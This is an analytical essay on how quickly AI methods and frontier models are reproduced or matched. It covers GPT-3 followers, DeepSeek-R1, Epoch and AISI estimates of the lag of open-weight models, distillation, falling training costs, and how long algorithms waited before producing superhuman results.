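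Some methods are hard to date even when the work is open. Cottier and colleagues had trouble dating pre-normalisation, which keeps training stable by rescaling the numbers that go into each layer of a network. They traced it to a 2019 paper, the earliest use they could find in a Transformer. Megatron-LM's developers cited two other models, GPT-2 and BERT, while GPT-2's developers cited a 2016 paper on image recognition. Touvron and colleagues credited GPT-3, from 2020. The possible starting dates span four years, which is too wide a range to show whether lags have shortened by a few months.

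Cottier and colleagues dropped some techniques. One was weight decay, which discourages a network from relying on very large parameters and might go back to a mathematics paper of 1943. Another was restarting training from a saved copy when the model's error suddenly jumps. PaLM's developers had reported doing this, but Cottier and colleagues suspected that many other teams did so without mentioning it.

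## How long it takes others to reproduce a leading AI system

It is often hard to tell when a company began using a published method, but finished systems have release dates, so researchers can measure how long competitors take to catch up with a leading system. "Catching up" can mean that another group repeats the leader's method, matches its test scores by any method, or releases an equally good model for others to download. A company can match a score without knowing how the leader achieved it, or repeat a method without releasing the resulting model.

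### GPT-3 and its followers

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces what happened next through case studies of GPT-3 and eight other models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta released OPT-175B after 23 months. It was the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, and the first equally good model that outside researchers could download.

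The seven-month figure runs from the publication of OpenAI's paper to December 2020, when DeepMind had Gopher but had not published it. DeepMind published it in December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI held back its paper for four months and DeepMind held back its own for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. DeepMind therefore had Gopher about 11 months after OpenAI could have published.

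The 23-month figure depends on what counts as a copy. Cottier required a copy to have the same design, be trained from scratch and score within 2 percent of the original. OPT-175B was about 2 percent worse on average across 14 tests, so it only just qualified, and he admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers also had to apply for access to OPT-175B. By mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, he was 90 percent confident that there was no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

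The main obstacle was the cost of computing. Cottier estimates that computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, cost about $49 million, compared with $6 million for OPT-175B two years later. Part of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. The next obstacle was expertise, since a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of this size. The method was less of a problem because OpenAI had published most of the details. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, saved roughly a month by copying GPT-3's settings, but still failed to match the model.

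Google and DeepMind already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they didn't know how useful such a model would be until GPT-3 came out. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up its followers. He guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have needed about six months to discover an equally capable model or the research behind it, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months.

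Cottier estimates that Meta spent only 78 days of the 23 months building its copy, including 33 days of training. For most of that time, no organisation with enough chips and skilled staff was trying to copy GPT-3 and publish the result, so the lag reflects budgets and interest as much as difficulty. His cost estimates are very uncertain, and all nine cases come from one branch of AI.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

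The lag was much shorter in the best-known recent case. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which the research institute Epoch AI counts as the first reasoning models. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores, which gives a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

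R1 matched o1's scores and was openly available, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether DeepSeek had repeated o1's method, because OpenAI hadn't published it. The lag shrinks to about six weeks if it is counted from December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1.

The drop from 23 months to 4.3 may overstate the acceleration, because the two tasks were different. Meta had to train a very large model from scratch, while DeepSeek needed to add reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a strong general model it had already built. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

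Researchers also reproduced some AI systems quickly before R1. Two graduate students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. GPT-3 may have taken longer mostly because it cost so much, in which case its long lag was unusual for its time.

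### How a test score becomes a lag in months

Famous cases are poor evidence of a trend because people remember the successes. Epoch AI instead compares the best open-weight model with the best closed models on every day of a chosen period. People can use closed models only through the developer's service. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

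Epoch found that open-weight models lagged the leading AI model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). By score alone, it matched the frontier just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so it was five months behind on the day of its release. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. If none had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have been more than six months.

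Epoch's own rule makes it easier for an open model to count as caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimates them many times from resampled test results, and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the comparisons. If the open model's estimated score must instead be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

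Measuring the gap in points gives a similar result to the stricter rule. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. At 6 points a year, the pace Epoch gives for models without reasoning, it would be 16 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the whole field speeds up, even if followers stay the same number of points behind.

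Epoch earlier estimated that the lag averaged three months, or about 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025. The increase to four months is small, and the newer average covers only five months, while the earlier one covers almost three years. Still, the two figures don't suggest that the lag kept falling.

The newer estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* each measure a single skill. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind the frontier on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October they were six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. These figures can't be compared directly with the four-month average, because a model can be closer to the frontier on some skills than on others.

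Both of Epoch's general estimates may be too short. Developers of closed models sometimes keep their best systems private, so the public frontier can be behind the real one. Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret.

### An early fall, then a plateau

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did find a shorter lag in one field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on hacking tasks and found that two open models from 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

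The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

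How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released on 24 April 2026. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* includes the model too, and uses another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Source | Test | Closest closed model | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (months) |
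|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 or more |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | None named | About 8 |

The same model can be two months or eight months behind the leading system, depending on the test. That six-month difference is larger than most of the changes people cite as evidence of a trend, so a shorter lag is weak evidence unless the tests stayed the same.

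Sources disagree even on whether open models have recently been catching up or falling behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half months. Both turning points are DeepSeek models released only about a month apart, and the direction of the trend tends to depend on which one a comparison starts from.

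The 17-benchmark analysis dates each gap by the open model's release, which avoids the right truncation that sorting by the closed model's release would cause. But this method only measures how long open models took to match older closed models, so it can't be used to predict how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and neither of the open models it tested had matched them. AISI says its result can't predict whether future open models will match them. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months, for GLM-5.2's successor GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

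Longer records suggest an earlier fall. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing outside data, says the general gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Together with the 23 months for GPT-3, this fits an early fall followed by a plateau of three to ten months, depending on the test. The evidence for a continuing fall is weak. The early fall is more believable, but its size is uncertain because the estimate relies heavily on GPT-3.

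Training time is another reason to expect a plateau. Even if a company knew how to copy a new model on the day it appeared, it would still have to train its own. *Keeping up with the GPTs* assumes that this takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Companies that already have a suitable base model can move faster, as DeepSeek did, but they still need time for experiments.

### Catching up without rediscovery

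A short lag can also give the wrong idea of how followers catch up. One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer can do this without knowing how others built the stronger model.

DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch compares their results:

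| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly caught up with R1 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but was more than 20 percentage points behind on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A study that used only MATH would report a very short lag, even though the model had learned only part of what R1 could do.

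Distillation needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough for R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax, as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch essay, guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broad capabilities severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Companies that want a strong reasoning model usually still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

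A distilled model can't come before the model it learns from, so a short lag is weak evidence of how soon the follower would have built an equally capable model without it. If leading companies stopped selling access to their best models, the lag could grow even if researchers shared ideas as quickly as before.

Developers can also shorten the measured lag by tuning a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily download. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American companies do, but he calls it naive to explain their success that way, because their models are strong.

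Some of the difference between public and private tests may have other causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests. Both would make the lag on private tests look too long, so the true lag may be between the public and private figures.

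Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. When it appeared in July 2026, it beat the top American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes a joint AISI and CAISI evaluation in which K3 did much worse than the leading American models at attacking software, though it beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggests distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. That would make sense if American models refused to produce the attacks a follower would need to copy. The evidence is thin, since CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall cyber capability on a single benchmark of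 41 tasks.

### The falling price of an old result

The cost of matching an old model also falls each year. Nanochat, a small language-model project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's AI chips for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip per hour:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000.

Karpathy puts the cost of training nanochat at $73, for three hours on a machine with eight modern chips. That is about one six-hundredth of the original cost seven years earlier, so the cost halved roughly every nine months.

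*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests how the saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (faster software) × 8 (better data) = 600.

This is a plausibility check rather than a measurement, and the essay's author admits to having no experience of training language models. But it shows how much nanochat relies on seven years of other people's work. For example, Karpathy used training data from a carefully selected collection of educational text, while OpenAI had used web pages linked from Reddit.

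A group with $1,000 in 2019 that wanted to match GPT-2 would have had to wait for the price to fall 43-fold, which takes about four years if the price halves every nine months. If the price halved twice as fast, the wait would be about two years. The group would have understood the method from the start in both cases, so falling costs can shorten the lag to reproduction without anyone learning about new ideas sooner.

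They also let more people use an old capability. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. For someone who wants to run a model at home, that lag matters more than how long a rival company with thousands of chips takes to catch up.

### Reproducing ordinary papers

Most machine-learning papers never attract a well-funded rival trying to reproduce them. Edward Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes attempts to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using their authors' code. Raff counted an attempt as successful if the new code confirmed at least three quarters of a paper's claims, and 63.5 percent of the attempts succeeded.

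The year of publication made no significant difference to whether Raff could reproduce a paper, which counts against the idea that papers had become easier to reproduce. Help from the authors seemed to matter far more. When Raff wrote to authors with questions, he reproduced 85 percent of the papers whose authors replied and 4 percent of those whose authors didn't. The replies probably don't explain the whole difference, because authors may also be more willing to reply when their paper is sound. Raff chose papers that interested him, so the success rate may not hold for the field as a whole. It also measures how often reproduction worked rather than how long it took.

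AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code over many steps, could make such attempts much cheaper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference from scratch, without the authors' code. The grading divided the work into 8,316 requirements, many drawn up with the papers' authors. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent on average.

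On three of the papers, machine-learning researchers who had or were working towards PhDs scored 41 percent after 48 hours, compared with 27 percent for an agent using o1. The agent was ahead in the first hours, but the researchers overtook it after about a day. Both AI models date from 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores are a baseline rather than a guide to what agents can do now. The scores also can't be compared with Raff's 63.5 percent, because *PaperBench* gives partial credit for each requirement, while Raff counted each paper as a success or a failure.

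## From algorithm to superhuman performance: has the gap narrowed?

The time rivals take to reproduce a leading system is counted from when that system was built, so it leaves out how long the underlying methods had already existed. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, measured that earlier period in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge. For each of six famous AI successes, he dated the main algorithm and the main dataset.

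| Success | Year | Main algorithm | Algorithm lag (years) | Main dataset | Dataset lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Web and news text | 0 |
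| Watson wins at *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects in photographs | 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 games | 2 |

The mean algorithm lag is about 18 years, and the mean dataset lag is under three. Wissner-Gross suggests that a shortage of good data may have held AI back more than a shortage of algorithms did.

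### A lag that grows by itself

The algorithm lags get longer almost all the way down the table. A straight line fitted to them rises by about 0.6 years per calendar year, so AI algorithms seem to have been taking longer to produce results.

The table can't show that, because all six algorithms appeared between 1983 and 1992, while the successes span 21 years. If every algorithm had appeared in 1988, the lag would be the year of the success minus 1988, so it would grow by exactly one year per calendar year. Because the later algorithms mostly belong to later successes, the actual slope is 0.6 rather than 1.

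Sorting the cases by the date of the algorithm, which would normally be fairer, also gives a rising lag. The two algorithms from 1983 and 1984 took 10 and 14 years, and the four from 1988 to 1992 took between 17 and 25. But six successes chosen with hindsight are too few to show whether the gap has narrowed, and each lag depends on which success is used as the end point. Convolutional networks, which look for patterns by passing small filters over an image, were reading handwritten numbers on bank cheques in the 1990s. Ending the count there would cut their lag from 25 years to less than ten. Mixture of experts, which divides a task among several specialised models, was used in Watson 20 years after the original paper and in DeepSeek-V3 after 33.

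### Which of the six matched people

Only two of the systems beat the best humans. Deep Blue narrowly won its six-game match against Garry Kasparov in 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Watson beat two of the most successful *Jeopardy!* champions, though it received the clues as text and could press the buzzer more reliably than they could.

GoogLeNet came close to human performance on ImageNet, with an error rate of about 6.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for a researcher who had practised the task. DeepMind's Atari program scored at least 75 percent of a professional tester's score, which DeepMind counted as human-level, in 29 of 49 games.

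Wissner-Gross claims only that Google's 2005 translation system was a breakthrough. Toral retested claims that systems had matched human translators, and only one held up, for a 2019 system translating from English to German. Measured to 2019, the lag is 31 years from the statistical method of 1988, but only two years from the Transformer, which had replaced that method.

Speech recognition is the weakest case. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the best machine results with those of human listeners. On sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, including some with added car noise, people got about 1 percent of the words wrong and the machine roughly ten times as many. Leeuwen (1995), also using *Journal* sentences, found a smaller gap, with native listeners averaging 2.6 percent errors and three recognition systems averaging 12.6 percent. A fourth system,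 tested only on American speakers, made 5.2 percent errors, still twice the human rate.

Those were sentences read aloud. Wissner-Gross describes the 1994 success as recognition of *spontaneous* speech, which was much harder for machines. Lippmann gives error rates on recorded telephone conversations of 43 percent for a good machine and 4 percent for human transcribers. In an experiment he describes, people held a conversation and later read out a transcript. The machine got 52.6 percent of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8 percent in the reading, which means that much of the difficulty came from the way people speak in conversation.

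A more defensible date is around 2017. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, report that error rates on a standard set of telephone conversations had fallen from 14 percent to 8.0, then 6.6, then below 6 percent within a few years. Microsoft's *Humans versus machines* describes Microsoft's and IBM's systems as on par with humans on older government test recordings. Counting to 2017 makes the lag 33 years instead of 10, the longest in the table. But Saon and colleagues credit deep learning for the progress, so the 1984 algorithm may no longer be the right starting point.

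### First versions and latest versions

Even where a system did match people, the algorithm in the table may not be the reason. Deep Blue's search method, NegaScout, refines alpha-beta search, which lets a program skip moves that can't affect its choice. Alpha-beta search dates back to the 1950s, and counting from then would make the lag about 40 years. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, attributes most of the machine's computing power to 480 custom chips. One of his original goals was to see what would happen if a good chess machine ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue searched more than 100 million positions a second, compared with about 700,000 for its predecessor of 1988. The database of grandmaster games helped only with the opening moves.

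Wissner-Gross also dates algorithms and datasets differently. He dates an algorithm from its first version, even when the winning system used a much later variant, but he often dates a dataset from the version the system used. For example, Watson's documents included Wikipedia, which he dates from a 2010 update. Dating Wikipedia from its start in 2001, as he would an algorithm, would raise the lag from one year to ten.

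The comparison changes even more if we date the algorithms the way Wissner-Gross dates the datasets. GoogLeNet's particular design was new in 2014, so its lag would be zero years, compared with four for ImageNet. DeepMind first published its Atari method in 2013, so its lag would be two years, the same as for the collection of games. Wissner-Gross concludes that the wait was about six times shorter after a dataset than after an algorithm, but much of that difference comes from how he chose the dates.

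A short dataset lag is also weak evidence that a lack of data had delayed the breakthrough. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the breakthrough, but anything a company makes for a project will be new when the project succeeds. IBM redesigned Deep Blue's chips after losing to Kasparov in 1996, so the same reasoning would imply that computer chess was delayed more by its chips than by a lack of data, because the chess database was already six years old.

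### Three later cases

The extended table includes a success only if an organised match or contest set the conditions. It measures each gap from the first publication of a method that was a main part of the system. It ignores backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, because nearly every modern system uses it. Systems usually combine several methods, so the table gives an old one and a newer one for each system.

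| Success | Year | Older method | Lag (years) | Newer method | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go | 2016 | Convolutional networks (1989) | 27 | Monte Carlo tree search (2006) | 10 |
| AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes | 2020 | Inferring contacts from related proteins (1994) | 26 | Transformer (2017) | 3 |
| Gemini reaches gold-medal standard in mathematics | 2025 | Policy-gradient learning (1992) | 33 | Transformer (2017) | 8 |

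AlphaGo is the only clear case of superhuman performance, since it won four games out of five against one of the world's best players. AlphaFold 2 was tested in a blind contest that compared its predictions with laboratory measurements rather than human predictions, because nobody works out protein shapes by eye.

Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and official graders confirmed its score. Some of the school pupils competing scored higher. This result isn't the latest in mathematics, but it has a fixed date and can be compared with human scores. Google said it had used reinforcement learning but didn't give the exact method, so the 1992 date assumes that it used the usual kind.

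The apparent trend in the lag depends on which methods are added to the original six cases. The lag grows by 0.7 years per calendar year with the older methods and shrinks by 0.1 years with the newer ones.

The shrinking version is also unfair, because it uses newer methods only for the newer systems. Google's 2005 translator used methods, published around 2003, for translating whole phrases. GoogLeNet used dropout, a 2012 method that keeps a network from memorising its training data. The Atari method dates from 2013. Counting from these dates gives a lag of about two years each, while the three later successes took 10, 3 and 8 years, so there is no sign that the lag has shortened when the same rule is applied to every system.

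### One match, six start dates

AlphaGo has many more than two possible start dates. Its neural networks suggested promising moves and judged positions, while Monte Carlo tree search played out many possible continuations. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how computer hardware shapes research, gives three dates for the invention of backpropagation alone (1963, 1976 and 1988) and two for convolutional networks.

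| Idea behind AlphaGo | Date | Lag to 2016 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, first version | 1963 | 53 |
| Convolutional networks, without backpropagation | 1982 | 34 |
| Convolutional networks, with backpropagation | 1989 | 27 |
| Policy-gradient learning | 1992 | 24 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | 10 |
| DeepMind's combination of these methods | 2016 | 0 |

Adding only AlphaGo to the original six cases gives a slope of 0.66 years per year with the 1989 date and 0.36 with the 2006 date, so changing that one date nearly halves the trend.

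The gap from each starting date measures something slightly different. The gap of zero is how quickly DeepMind used its own invention, and the gap of 27 years is how long a basic design existed before it helped beat a Go champion. For the spread of ideas, 2006 is probably the most useful starting date, because tree search quickly became the standard method in computer Go and AlphaGo's developers built on it. But that date leaves out the neural networks, which were AlphaGo's main advantage over earlier Go programs.

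### Waiting for data

If a shortage of data explains the long waits, a success should follow soon after the right data becomes available, and should be impossible without it. AlphaFold 2 meets at least the second condition. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, each determined through laboratory work. AlphaFold 2 came 49 years after the archive opened in 1971, but only about two years after the last structures DeepMind used to train it.

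Go fails the test. AlphaGo first learned from games between strong human players, but in October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Human games had saved some work, but they weren't necessary once there was enough computing power for AlphaGo Zero to generate its own.

Jack Morris, an AI researcher, extends the data argument to language models in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025). He lists four breakthroughs and connects each to a new source of data:

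- Deep neural networks, from 2012, learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs.
- Transformers, from 2017, learned from text on the web.
- Chatbots, from 2022, learned from people's ratings of answers.
- Reasoning models, from 2024, learned from verifiers, which are programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

Morris argues that the mechanisms behind all four breakthroughs existed by the 1990s. If so, the algorithm lag is at least 12 years for the first and at least 24 for the last, and the change was in the data.

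The dates don't fit this idea well. Calculators and compilers had existed for decades before 2024, and the web already held a huge amount of text in 2005, when Google used it for translation. Companies can pay people to rate answers at any time, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained programs from human preferences in 2017. Of the four resources, only ImageNet was new shortly before the breakthrough. The other three became useful once models were good enough to learn from them. For example, a model that never gets an answer right can't learn from a program that checks answers.

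The best direct comparison of data and methods is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, the 2025 data cut the compute needed to reach the 2019 level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

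Those two savings would multiply to about 44 if they were independent. But the measured improvement from using both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, so the two overlap or the estimates are noisy. The models were also tiny by commercial standards. Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from almost any text. And many improvements to the recipes were meant to keep very large training runs from failing, so a small experiment would not show their main benefit.

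Even a larger experiment with the same result would only partly support Wissner-Gross and Morris. Most of the text collections came from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. They improved because researchers selected pages better, for example by training a program to predict which ones would help a model learn. This is as much a new method as a new dataset, and someone who had thought of it in 2019 could have applied it to pages already in the archive.

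### Waiting for hardware

Hooker argues that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are as good. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors do this poorly because they process instructions one after another and have to keep moving data to and from memory. Graphics processors, developed for games and films, do many simple calculations at once, and researchers started to train neural networks on them in the 2000s.

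Her best evidence is a pair of experiments. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. The basic idea was the same, and a year was too short for general advances in computing to explain the difference. Suitable hardware had made the experiment affordable for far more researchers.

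Software can also delay the use of an idea. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Anyone who wanted to try a network had to do more of the programming themselves, and publication dates don't reflect that extra work.

Still, hardware alone doesn't explain why the breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012. The first papers that Hooker cites on neural networks and graphics processors are from 2004 to 2006, six to eight years earlier, and the ImageNet dataset arrived in between. The simplest reading is that the breakthrough needed both the hardware and the dataset, in which case the delay has no single cause. Hooker thinks breakthroughs usually need several conditions to be right at once, and she admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on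 different hardware.

Chess supports her argument in a different way. Designing special hardware for one task was rarely worth the money while ordinary processors kept getting faster, but the prestige of beating a human champion attracted sponsors to chess. IBM could therefore build chips for the idea instead of waiting for general-purpose computers to become fast enough. This may be part of the reason Deep Blue's algorithm lag was as short as 14 years.

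Specialised hardware may also make lags more unequal. According to Hooker, a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that are already popular. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips made for standard neural networks. Ideas that fit today's chips could spread faster than ever while unusual ones take longer, and a list of successes would include only the ideas that fit.

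### Gains that appear only at large scale

Developers can know about an idea and still have good reason to wait, because some ideas are hardly worth using until models get big. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers published it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a major problem. It later became important in much larger models, including Google's PaLM in 2022.

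Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how common this is. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs compute C, the new one needs C / f(C), where f(C) is the gain. This allows the gain to vary with scale, whereas most earlier studies had assumed it was constant.

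The first experiments were ablations, which removed or replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplied together, the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of network, but a model with all the changes improved only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers would therefore exaggerate the progress.

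The next experiment compared three designs at a range of sizes. One was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one piece at a time and was the usual choice before Transformers. The others were a modern Transformer and a "retro" version without the main improvements made since 2017. They measured each model's loss, L, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the results fit

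LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. Setting the two equal shows how much compute each needs for the same result. The Transformer's gain comes out proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The retro Transformer's exponent was −0.089, close to the modern one, so the improvements since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

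This contradicts Morris's suggestion that without Transformers, researchers might have got much the same results from LSTMs or something else trained on the same data. He cites another design, a state-space model, that roughly matched an early type of Transformer after about a year of adjustments. That result may well be right, but by these measurements an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much compute as a Transformer at 2017 compute budgets, and the gap would have kept growing.

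Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The estimated gains since the LSTM are

352 (early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

Their unrounded total is 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total's logarithm. At small scales, all the improvements they tested or found in other papers together come to less than 100.

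The total is much less certain than the direction. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, while holding the fit fixed at 10^16 operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. An abstract of the same work that Gundlach and colleagues published for a 2026 conference gives 6,930. Both this figure and the original total are well below the 22,000 that Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models for roughly the same period. The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs.

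Ho makes the same complaint about the extrapolation in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, but still finds the argument fairly persuasive. Josephson reports a similar pattern from smaller experiments. His team combined three improvements that work at any size and got a gain of 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters, compared with 10 to 50 or more for the Transformer at large scale. The Transformer figure came from other people's papers, so the comparison is less controlled than it sounds.

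### When the budget decides the date

If many ideas become worthwhile only at a certain scale, the growth of computing budgets will affect how long they wait. Suppose a method needs k times as much compute as researchers typically have when it first appears, and budgets grow by a factor of g each year. The lag is then

ln(k) / ln(g) years.

If researchers spend the same amount every year and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, g is 1.41, and a method that needs 1,000 times the usual computing budget becomes feasible after 20 years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, the lag is about five years. It falls by three quarters without anyone learning of the method sooner, as with the falling cost of matching GPT-2. If budget growth later slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the lag for a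 new method that needed 1,000 times the budget at that time would be 17 years.

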